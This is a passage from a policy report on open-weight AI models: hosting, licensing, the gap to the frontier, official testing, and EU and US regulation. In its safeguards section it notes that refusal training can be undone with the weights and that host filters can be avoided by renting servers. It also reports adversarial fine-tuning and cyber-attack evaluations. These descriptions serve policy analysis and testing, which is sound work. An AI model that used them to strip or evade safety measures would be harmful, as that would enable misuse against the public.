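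The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three classes. The middle class requires inference code, but the lowest does not. The framework does not limit how far another company's server may differ from the developer's. Even if a model meets the strictest definition of openness, most of its tool calls could fail on another company's server, as Kimi K2's did on vLLM.

### Amodei's argument that openness matters little

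Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case against attaching much importance to open weights in a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Amodei called open source "a red herring" in AI, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He argued that outsiders can't read a model's weights as they would source code, so many people can't improve a model together the way programmers improve a shared program. Large models are also hard to run, he said, and "ultimately you have to host it on the cloud". When Kantrowitz suggested that an open model might be free, Amodei replied that it wasn't, because "someone has to make it fast on inference".

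Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run K3 on their own machines. In *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, the Chinese commentator 张 (2026) disputes Moonshot's launch claim that everyone can now download and deploy the model. 张 estimates that the cheapest suitable server costs around two million yuan, so cloud companies can deploy K3 but ordinary people cannot.

But 张 uses the price of buying a server, and people can rent one instead. At late-November prices, a 40-hour experiment on eight B300s costs about $3,500, which is too much for a hobby but which many university laboratories could afford. For small models, Amodei's point no longer holds at all. According to The Innermost Loop, Simon Willison found that Qwen3.8-27B could run on a laptop and power a coding agent capably, though at its highest reasoning effort it once spent 21 minutes on one drawing.

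Amodei's conclusion is also limited to competition. Kantrowitz had asked whether open models threatened Anthropic's business, and Amodei answered that only a model's quality matters to a competitor. A customer may care about other things, such as having a choice of host. Even as an answer about competition, it is less convincing now. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that generate Anthropic's revenue.

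Nobody can send Moonshot a small correction to K3's weights the way a programmer can send one to vLLM, but outsiders can improve the software around a model's weights. They sped up K3's kernels, wrote a chat template for it, and fixed the engines that ran Llama 4 badly. Every host could then use those improvements, and some of them also help with other models.

Amodei added that Anthropic increasingly lets customers do things through the cloud that they might otherwise do with weights, such as fine-tuning, and that it was exploring ways to let them examine a model's internal activity. This may satisfy many businesses, but the company still decides which experiments are possible. Kaya's study of refusals, for instance, depended on editing the weights directly, which would be difficult through any ordinary API.

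### Chan's argument about other companies' chips

A developer can also release a model so that other companies will host it. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that a developer can "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". This can help Chinese developers such as Moonshot, because US export controls limit the chips they can buy. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access, while other companies serve the customers it doesn't have the capacity to serve.

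The events of July 2026 fit this account well. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, a week after it stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked capacity. 张 lists Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean among the services ready to host it that day. Chan predicted that Databricks would host K3, and Databricks now has terms of use for Kimi models. Hosts outside China can also run K3 on B300s, which Moonshot can't legally buy.

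Moonshot had planned the release before it paused subscriptions, so the shortage didn't cause the release. The number of hosts doesn't show how much capacity they added, or whether Moonshot's own customers got better service. Chan's claim about motive is plausible, but measuring the effect would require traffic figures from the hosts.

The choice of hosts is the strongest argument that openness is more than nominal, because a customer who is unhappy with one host can move to another without changing models. Switching doesn't always save money, but hosts also differ in speed, context length and reliability. Claude is also available through several clouds, but Anthropic decides whether those clouds may offer it.

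### How Kimi K3's licence limits hosting

Moonshot has some of the same control over K3. It released K2 under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition, that companies display the name "Kimi K2" in any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue (quoted in Willison, 2026). K3's licence is stricter for companies that sell access to the model. Its revenue threshold is $20 million a year, a twelfth of K2's, and companies above it need a separate contract instead of only having to display the model's name.

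Interconnected, a technology blog, calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot can use these agreements to earn money from other companies' servers. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot has been seeking revenue-sharing deals with large US technology companies and has reportedly signed similar ones with smaller platforms. This adds to Chan's argument because Moonshot may gain both computing capacity and a share of the revenue from it.

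It also means that large hosts can compete to serve K3 only if Moonshot consents. In principle, Moonshot could refuse a host or charge it so much that the host couldn't undercut the official API. Artificial Analysis lists 11 providers, so Moonshot evidently hasn't kept many out. But a customer who needs a choice of hosts is safer with a model under the Apache licence, which lets any company host the model without an agreement.

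Moonshot AI's rule applies to services that sell inference or fine-tuning of K3, not to products that use the model for a particular function. A software company can therefore build K3 into a legal-research tool without signing a hosting agreement, and a bank can run K3 internally.

Such private deployment is another good reply to Amodei. An organisation can keep its data in-house, keep its model version fixed and fine-tune the model on confidential documents. This matters most to hospitals, banks and governments, some of which can afford K3's hardware.

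People who use K3 through a host have fewer rights than people who download it. Databricks' terms describe the Kimi models as "proprietary" and forbid customers from using the models or their output to build or train anything that competes with them. A customer who wants to train a small model on K3's answers should read the host's terms as well as Moonshot's licence.

### The July 2026 industry letter

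In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted. 张 counted 25 signatories at first and 133 four days later. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

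The letter claims that open weights expand access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. It defines open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure", but running K3 requires a very large server. The signatories seem aware of this problem, since they also ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers.

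There is good evidence that open weights expand access through hosts. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models, so open models' share across the whole market is probably much lower. But start-ups clearly build on open models without training their own, as the letter claims.

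Open weights give customers control over the model they use, with some qualifications. A host can't withdraw weights that a customer has saved, and nobody can raise their price. But a company without its own servers still depends on a host, and switching hosts takes work.

Many signatories, including chipmakers, hosting companies and firms that build inference engines, would profit from wider use of open models. 张 notes that data centres bring in more than nine-tenths of NVIDIA's revenue, and NVIDIA earns money whichever model its customers run. OpenAI and Google signed too, although they keep their best models closed. Anthropic sells only closed models, so it also has an interest in the outcome. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show that any are false.

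The two sides are closer on access, competition and control than the headlines suggested. In a statement Anthropic published three days after the letter, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that they expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He mainly objected to the letter's claims about safety, which depend on how people might misuse the models.

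### Knowledge as well as weights

When Moonshot announced its Vendor Verifier, it wrote, "Weights are open. The knowledge to run them correctly must be too." As more companies host a model, its developer has less control over quality. Users who get bad answers can't tell whether the model or the host is at fault, and Moonshot fears that they will stop trusting open models altogether.

The measured differences between hosts of gpt-oss-120b support the point about quality. The prediction about trust is harder to support, because open models gained users during the same period. Moonshot also has a commercial reason to worry, since a badly run copy of K3 makes the company look bad.

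Moonshot has only partly met its own standard. It helped engine developers before K3's release and published tests for other hosts. But its releases have left out things that hosts needed, such as K3's standard chat template and the component that kept K2's tool calls valid.

A survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData suggests how much this missing knowledge matters. Of the developers surveyed, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla concludes that the problem is "tooling, not capability". The table shows some challenges that 1,411 developers named.

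| Challenge | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or compute costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty evaluating or comparing models | 18% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

These answers support the second half of Mozilla's conclusion better than the first. Relatively few developers complained about the models' performance, but cost was the most common complaint by a small margin. Mozilla points out that larger companies put closed models into production more often than smaller ones do, but not open models, so a bigger budget doesn't seem to solve the problem. That is reasonable evidence, though companies may choose open models for more experimental projects, which would lower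 the production rate however good the tools were. Mozilla also campaigns for open technology, so it has little reason to blame the models.

### How long frontier ability takes to reach a home computer

People who can't afford a large server can wait for a smaller model to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models that run on a single top gaming GPU, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, match the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost under $2,500 at the time of the estimate, which uses models released up to August 2025. Epoch doesn't seem to have updated it since.

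In Epoch's data, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index in December 2024. Qwen3 30B-A3B, which fits on a gaming card when quantised, scored 53 in a version released at the end of July 2025, a lag of just under eight months. Epoch warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

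For open models of any size, the lag is shorter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November, but the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

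These figures probably make open models look somewhat better than they are. Raschka notes that closed developers may have had equally good models in private for some time. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to performance on new tasks.

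A company with a large server or a good hosting provider can therefore use models close to the current frontier, while someone with a gaming PC can use models roughly equal to last year's frontier. Mozilla found the same pattern on 1 September 2026. The best open model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that fitted on one GPU scored 23 points below. Two weeks earlier, The Innermost Loop had somewhat overstated Qwen3.8-27B's ability by crediting it with "frontier capability".

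Older hardware gains from newer models. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open model for a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory scored 10 on the same index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. But the later score is for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which fits in that memory only if most of its weights are reduced to about two bits each. The score probably comes from the full model, so the laptop version may be considerably worse.

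Many people don't need a frontier model. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reports a study of more than a million real queries in which local models answered 89% of everyday chat and reasoning questions as well as a leading cloud model. This finding doesn't extend to long agent tasks.

Epoch AI describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, which is true of the smallest ones. But a $2,500 graphics card costs far more than most of those people can spend, so a cheap hosted model is likely to be more accessible to them.

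### What a release could include

Developers can't do much about GPU prices, but they could make their models easier to run well. Each of the following additions would have helped with a documented fault.

| Addition | What it would contain | A fault it would have helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Reference outputs | Exact token numbers for test prompts, and token probabilities for fixed answers | K2's missing cue to reply |
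| Tested settings | Sampling values, effort levels and output limits for each mode, in a file that engines can read | Wrong sampling settings with K2 Thinking |
| Conformance suite | Conversations with tools and earlier reasoning, raw outputs for testing parsers, and a check of the effort setting | Azure's ignored effort setting |
| List of extra API steps | Everything the developer's server does before and after the model runs | K2's foreign tool-call IDs |
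| Early access | A final checkpoint for engine developers before the public release | Llama 4's first days |

Reference outputs must be compared with care, because a correct server may still choose different tokens. Suppose the developer publishes 1,000 prompts, each with a 500-token answer and the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at every position. A deployer first checks that the prompts produce the same token numbers, which should match exactly. The deployer then feeds the published answers through the model and compares its probabilities with the published ones. The server doesn't choose any tokens in this test, so one small difference can't change the rest of an answer.

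The developer should also run the test on several kinds of chip and publish how much the probabilities normally vary. At 8 bytes per entry, the file would take about 80 MB, a tiny addition to K3's 1.56 TB. The file would also let people test a model after its developer withdraws the official API.

This test covers only prefill, so it would miss faults in decode, sampling and the parser. The conformance suite would have to check those by generating new answers and comparing average scores. Moonshot's verifier already does much of this for Kimi models. A public suite can catch many accidental mistakes, though it won't stop a dishonest host.

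Moonshot already promises infrastructure providers early access, which can give selected hosts an advantage over others such as Umans. If developers prioritize open engines such as vLLM and SGLang, every host benefits on release day.

None of this would help someone whose only computer is a laptop. They would benefit most from official small versions of the model. DeepSeek released six with R1, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it made by training smaller models on R1's answers (distillation). Most people who said they were running DeepSeek at home in 2025 were using one of these. Moonshot released no such versions of K3. A distilled model would have its own strengths and weaknesses, so its developer would need to publish separate scores, settings and reference outputs.

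## Safeguards, official testing and regulation

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how other people run it. The safety of an open-weight service therefore depends on both the developer and whoever runs the model, and regulators have to decide what to require of each.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Some protections are part of the trained model, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used filters from its work on GPT-4o to remove harmful material from the training text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It then trained the models to refuse illicit requests and resist jailbreaks.

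Other protections belong to the service around the model. Filters can check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Account checks establish who the customer is. Monitoring can reveal a harmful pattern across many requests that look innocent individually.

| Safeguard | Part of | What happens when someone else runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The weights | It stays, but further training can add the missing knowledge |
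| Trained refusals | The weights | They stay unless someone trains them away |
| Input and output filters | The service | The deployer must add them |
| Account checks and bans | The service | The deployer must add them |
| Usage monitoring | The service | The deployer must add it |
| Withdrawing the model | The service | The developer can't withdraw copies |

OpenAI's warning that some deployers need extra safeguards refers to the service rows. How much a deployer must add depends on its users. A company whose own staff use the model behind a login already knows who they are, and may need little beyond access controls and logging. A public chatbot also needs filters and a way to block abusive accounts. Filters take computing power, and one that checks a complete answer stops the service from showing the text as the model writes it.

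Trained refusals are the weaker of the two protections in the weights. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute, people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Quantisation can also change refusals by accident. Filtering the training data is probably harder to undo because the model never learned the removed material, but a user could still put some of it in the prompt.

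To test what an attacker might turn gpt-oss-120b into, OpenAI fine-tuned one private version to be as capable as possible in biology and chemistry, and another in cybersecurity. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached what OpenAI calls "High" capability. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version.

This is the right kind of test for an open release, because attackers can modify the weights too. But OpenAI was judging its own product, using 2025 training methods, and it can't recall the model if someone finds a better method.

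Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only the safeguards built into the weights would still work in copies that other people run on their own machines.

### Does the difficulty of deployment limit misuse?

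Running a large open model well takes money and skill, which might keep some people from misusing it. Someone with little experience may give up or end up with a much weaker model than the one the developer tested.

The cost argument is weak because people can rent hardware instead of buying it. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated corporate network, using 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The same run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. Someone who wants to avoid a host's filters can rent a server by the hour and run the model on it.

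Skill is a barrier mainly for the first people to deploy a model. Once vLLM publishes a launch command, or a volunteer repairs a template, anyone can copy it. Many of the remaining problems, such as those Umans solved after its first day with Kimi K3, concern serving many customers quickly, so a person who needs only one conversation at a time doesn't have to solve them.

A small model such as gpt-oss-20b removes most of both barriers, but it is also much less capable than K3, so the models that are easiest to deploy are less dangerous. This is the best remaining version of the argument, and it applies to people who want to run the largest models privately, without a hosting company.

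Reliability may matter less to an attacker than to a business. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven. A company wouldn't buy a tool that fails nine times in ten, but an attacker can pay for more attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the success rate against a well-protected company would probably be lower.

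There is little direct evidence of how much deployment problems hinder people, because those who give up are hard to count. The known cases suggest that these problems delay capable users by days or weeks. AISI found that leading open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months. Defenders can use that longer gap to prepare, but they shouldn't expect deployment problems to extend it much.

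### Hosting companies as a point of control

Since most users of large open models go through hosts, rules for hosts could restore some of the missing safeguards. Like the developer of a closed model, a host controls access, so it can filter requests, keep records and ban customers. There are also far fewer hosts to regulate than people who could download the weights. Moonshot AI could add safety conditions to the agreements that its licence requires from large hosts.

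Account checks can be difficult, however. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A small host would probably find such checks at least as difficult.

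Rules for hosts also do not cover anyone who runs the model privately. A customer may move to a host in another country, or rent GPUs from a company that never sees the prompts. Requiring GPU rental companies to read their customers' traffic would remove the privacy that leads hospitals and banks to choose open models. Checking who rents a large cluster is less intrusive, but provides little information about how the customer uses it.

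The United States has begun to regulate rented computing power. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get around existing export restrictions. The rule covers access to chips and servers, not the publication of weights.

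Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Large hosts and clusters are plausible chokepoints for a model like K3, but a model that runs on a laptop has hardly any.

### What official tests should report

Governments test open models to learn what people could do with them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is responsible for this testing. NIST uses the acronym CAISSI for the center in its newest notices.

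CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind leading American ones. On cybersecurity tests, K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and 40.0% on Cybench, while gpt-oss scored 42.2% and 49.5%. CAISI's published results don't include where the model ran, at what precision or with which settings. For its methods, CAISI refers readers to its September 2025 report on DeepSeek's models. That report was published before K2 Thinking existed, so it can't include the template revision or engine version used for K2 Thinking.

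These details could have affected the scores. In the same month, Moonshot's own test found that at least 13% of tool calls were invalid on several hosts of K2 Thinking. An agent that needs 20 valid calls in a row and can't retry would finish its task 82% of the time if 99% of its calls were valid, but only 6% of the time if 87% were. Real agents can usually retry, so the loss would be smaller, but a tester who missed the fault would still underestimate what the model could do. There is no evidence that CAISI's set-up had this fault, but readers can't rule it out from the published results.

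The hardware and software used to run a model can affect its security scores, even when the model is small. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Durner reports running security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b on an RTX 5090 gaming card with Hugging Face's Transformers library and on an H100 with vLLM. The scores sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more, so a security score for gpt-oss-20b is hard to interpret without knowing the set-up. Because both the chip and the software changed, the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

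CAISI's later reports include more detail, as the table shows.

| Model and date of report | Hardware | Precision | Settings | Developer's scores reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | H200s and B200s | Not stated | Developer's recommendations | GPQA-Diamond |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | H200s, B200s and B300s | FP8 | Developer's recommendations | GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 |
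| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with UK AISI) | Not stated | Not stated | Token limit for one test | Not stated |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most complete official evaluation. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version. For the maths tests it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and without that prompt the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

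Reproducing the developer's scores is a sensible way to catch faults, but GPQA-Diamond and AIME are both question-and-answer tests. A server with a broken tool-call parser could pass them and still do badly on the agent tasks that matter most for cybersecurity. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did nearly as well as leading models on science and maths questions but fell well behind on agent tasks in programming and cybersecurity. A parser fault could explain part of that pattern, but not V4 Pro's poor results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, so a real difference in ability seems more likely. Reproducing one of the developer's agentic scores would help settle the question.

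For K3, the two institutes ran only some of their tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't describe. They published the results four days before the planned release of the weights. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, ExploitBench. They score GLM-5.2 at 24% on this benchmark, while CAISI had reported 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points, two weeks earlier. The institutes don't explain the small difference.

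The results of safeguard tests also depend on the deployment. CAISI tested the refusals of closed American models with their service-level filters switched on, but added no filters to GLM-5.2. This matches what a self-hosting user would get, but CAISI warns that results could differ on Z.ai's own API. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

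NAAIMES, an international network of official testing bodies, gives similar advice. Its *Best Practice* (2026) warns that quantisation, engine bugs and faulty chat templates can degrade a model in ways that average scores don't reveal, particularly when testers host it themselves. It advises testers to record the provider and all known serving details, and to investigate large differences from published scores. The network wrote this guidance for simpler automated tests, but says many of the practices also apply to agents.

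An official report on an open model should therefore name the exact checkpoint, engine version, chips, precision, template, sampling settings, output limit and harness. A poor set-up is a greater problem in a risk assessment than in a product review, because attackers can spend months after the release improving their set-up, and the model may then perform better for them than it did in the government's tests. AISI acknowledges that its results probably underestimate open models slightly, because it didn't try to optimise their performance.

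### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, whether open or closed. Developers have had four basic duties since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them a year later:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
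- publish a summary of the training content

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely, and if the weights, architecture and usage information are public. They still have to meet the other two.

The second duty covers much of the information deployers lack, including the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the tools and infrastructure needed to integrate the model. The exemption is based on the assumption that an open release's usage documentation already provides this information, but the missing templates and settings described earlier show that it doesn't always do so.

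Many models called "open" don't qualify for the exemption. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses or above a certain scale. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign such an agreement, so it probably doesn't qualify.

The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for training is six operations per active parameter per token. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used, but 16 trillion would be normal for a large recent model.

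By contrast, OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. Even if every chip had run at its full 16-bit speed, the total would be about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model may take on a developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for the modification's computing power at one third of what was used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other models. These duties cover only the modification.

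| Change to the model | Training compute | Does the deployer become its provider? |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt, sampling settings or engine | None | No |
| Rounding the finished weights to 4 bits | Little or none | No |
| LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning | Usually far below a third | Very rarely |
| A very large further training run | More than a third | Yes |

For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the original training compute is about 700,000 H100-hours. This would cost about $1.9 million at October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, and a server with eight H100s would need ten years to do it. Nearly all deployers can therefore modify the model without becoming its provider. A company that sells a product built on it may still have other duties under the Act, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

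Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a change affects safety. Removing trained refusals can take a tiny fraction of the original compute, and a bad 4-bit conversion can alter them without any training. Neither would make the modifier a provider under this test. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve this, because it would burden thousands of harmless fine-tuning projects and still miss the harmful changes that need the least compute. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue more generally that current governance frameworks aren't equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass.

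### US policy in late 2026

The US government reviews some advanced models before release, but its framework currently exempts American open-weight ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, after officials met technology companies in August. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the voluntary review covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. Open models could be reviewed later if their abilities increase sharply. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it remains unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers.

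An August article in Tech Policy Press argued that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that they shouldn't be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. Reviewing open models before release is more valuable than reviewing closed ones, because a developer can still correct a closed model afterward. Exempting open models does less harm while American ones trail the best closed models by months, provided that officials notice when one catches up. A voluntary American review would also do little about Chinese developers, who make the strongest open models.

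The US has acted against those developers more slowly than some observers expected. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to add Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. China was reportedly considering export limits too, including on open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the list over alleged copying of American models. Zhou describes a narrower approach of procurement bans, technical defences against copying, and support for American open models. A company that sells to the government should therefore check its contracts before building a product on Kimi or GLM.

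Support for American open models has limits too. The White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). On 2 December, a software trade group was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

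Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights. A government could order domestic hosts to stop serving a model and forbid companies to use it, which would affect most users of K3. But it couldn't delete the copies people already have, and a model that fits on a laptop would remain easy to run.
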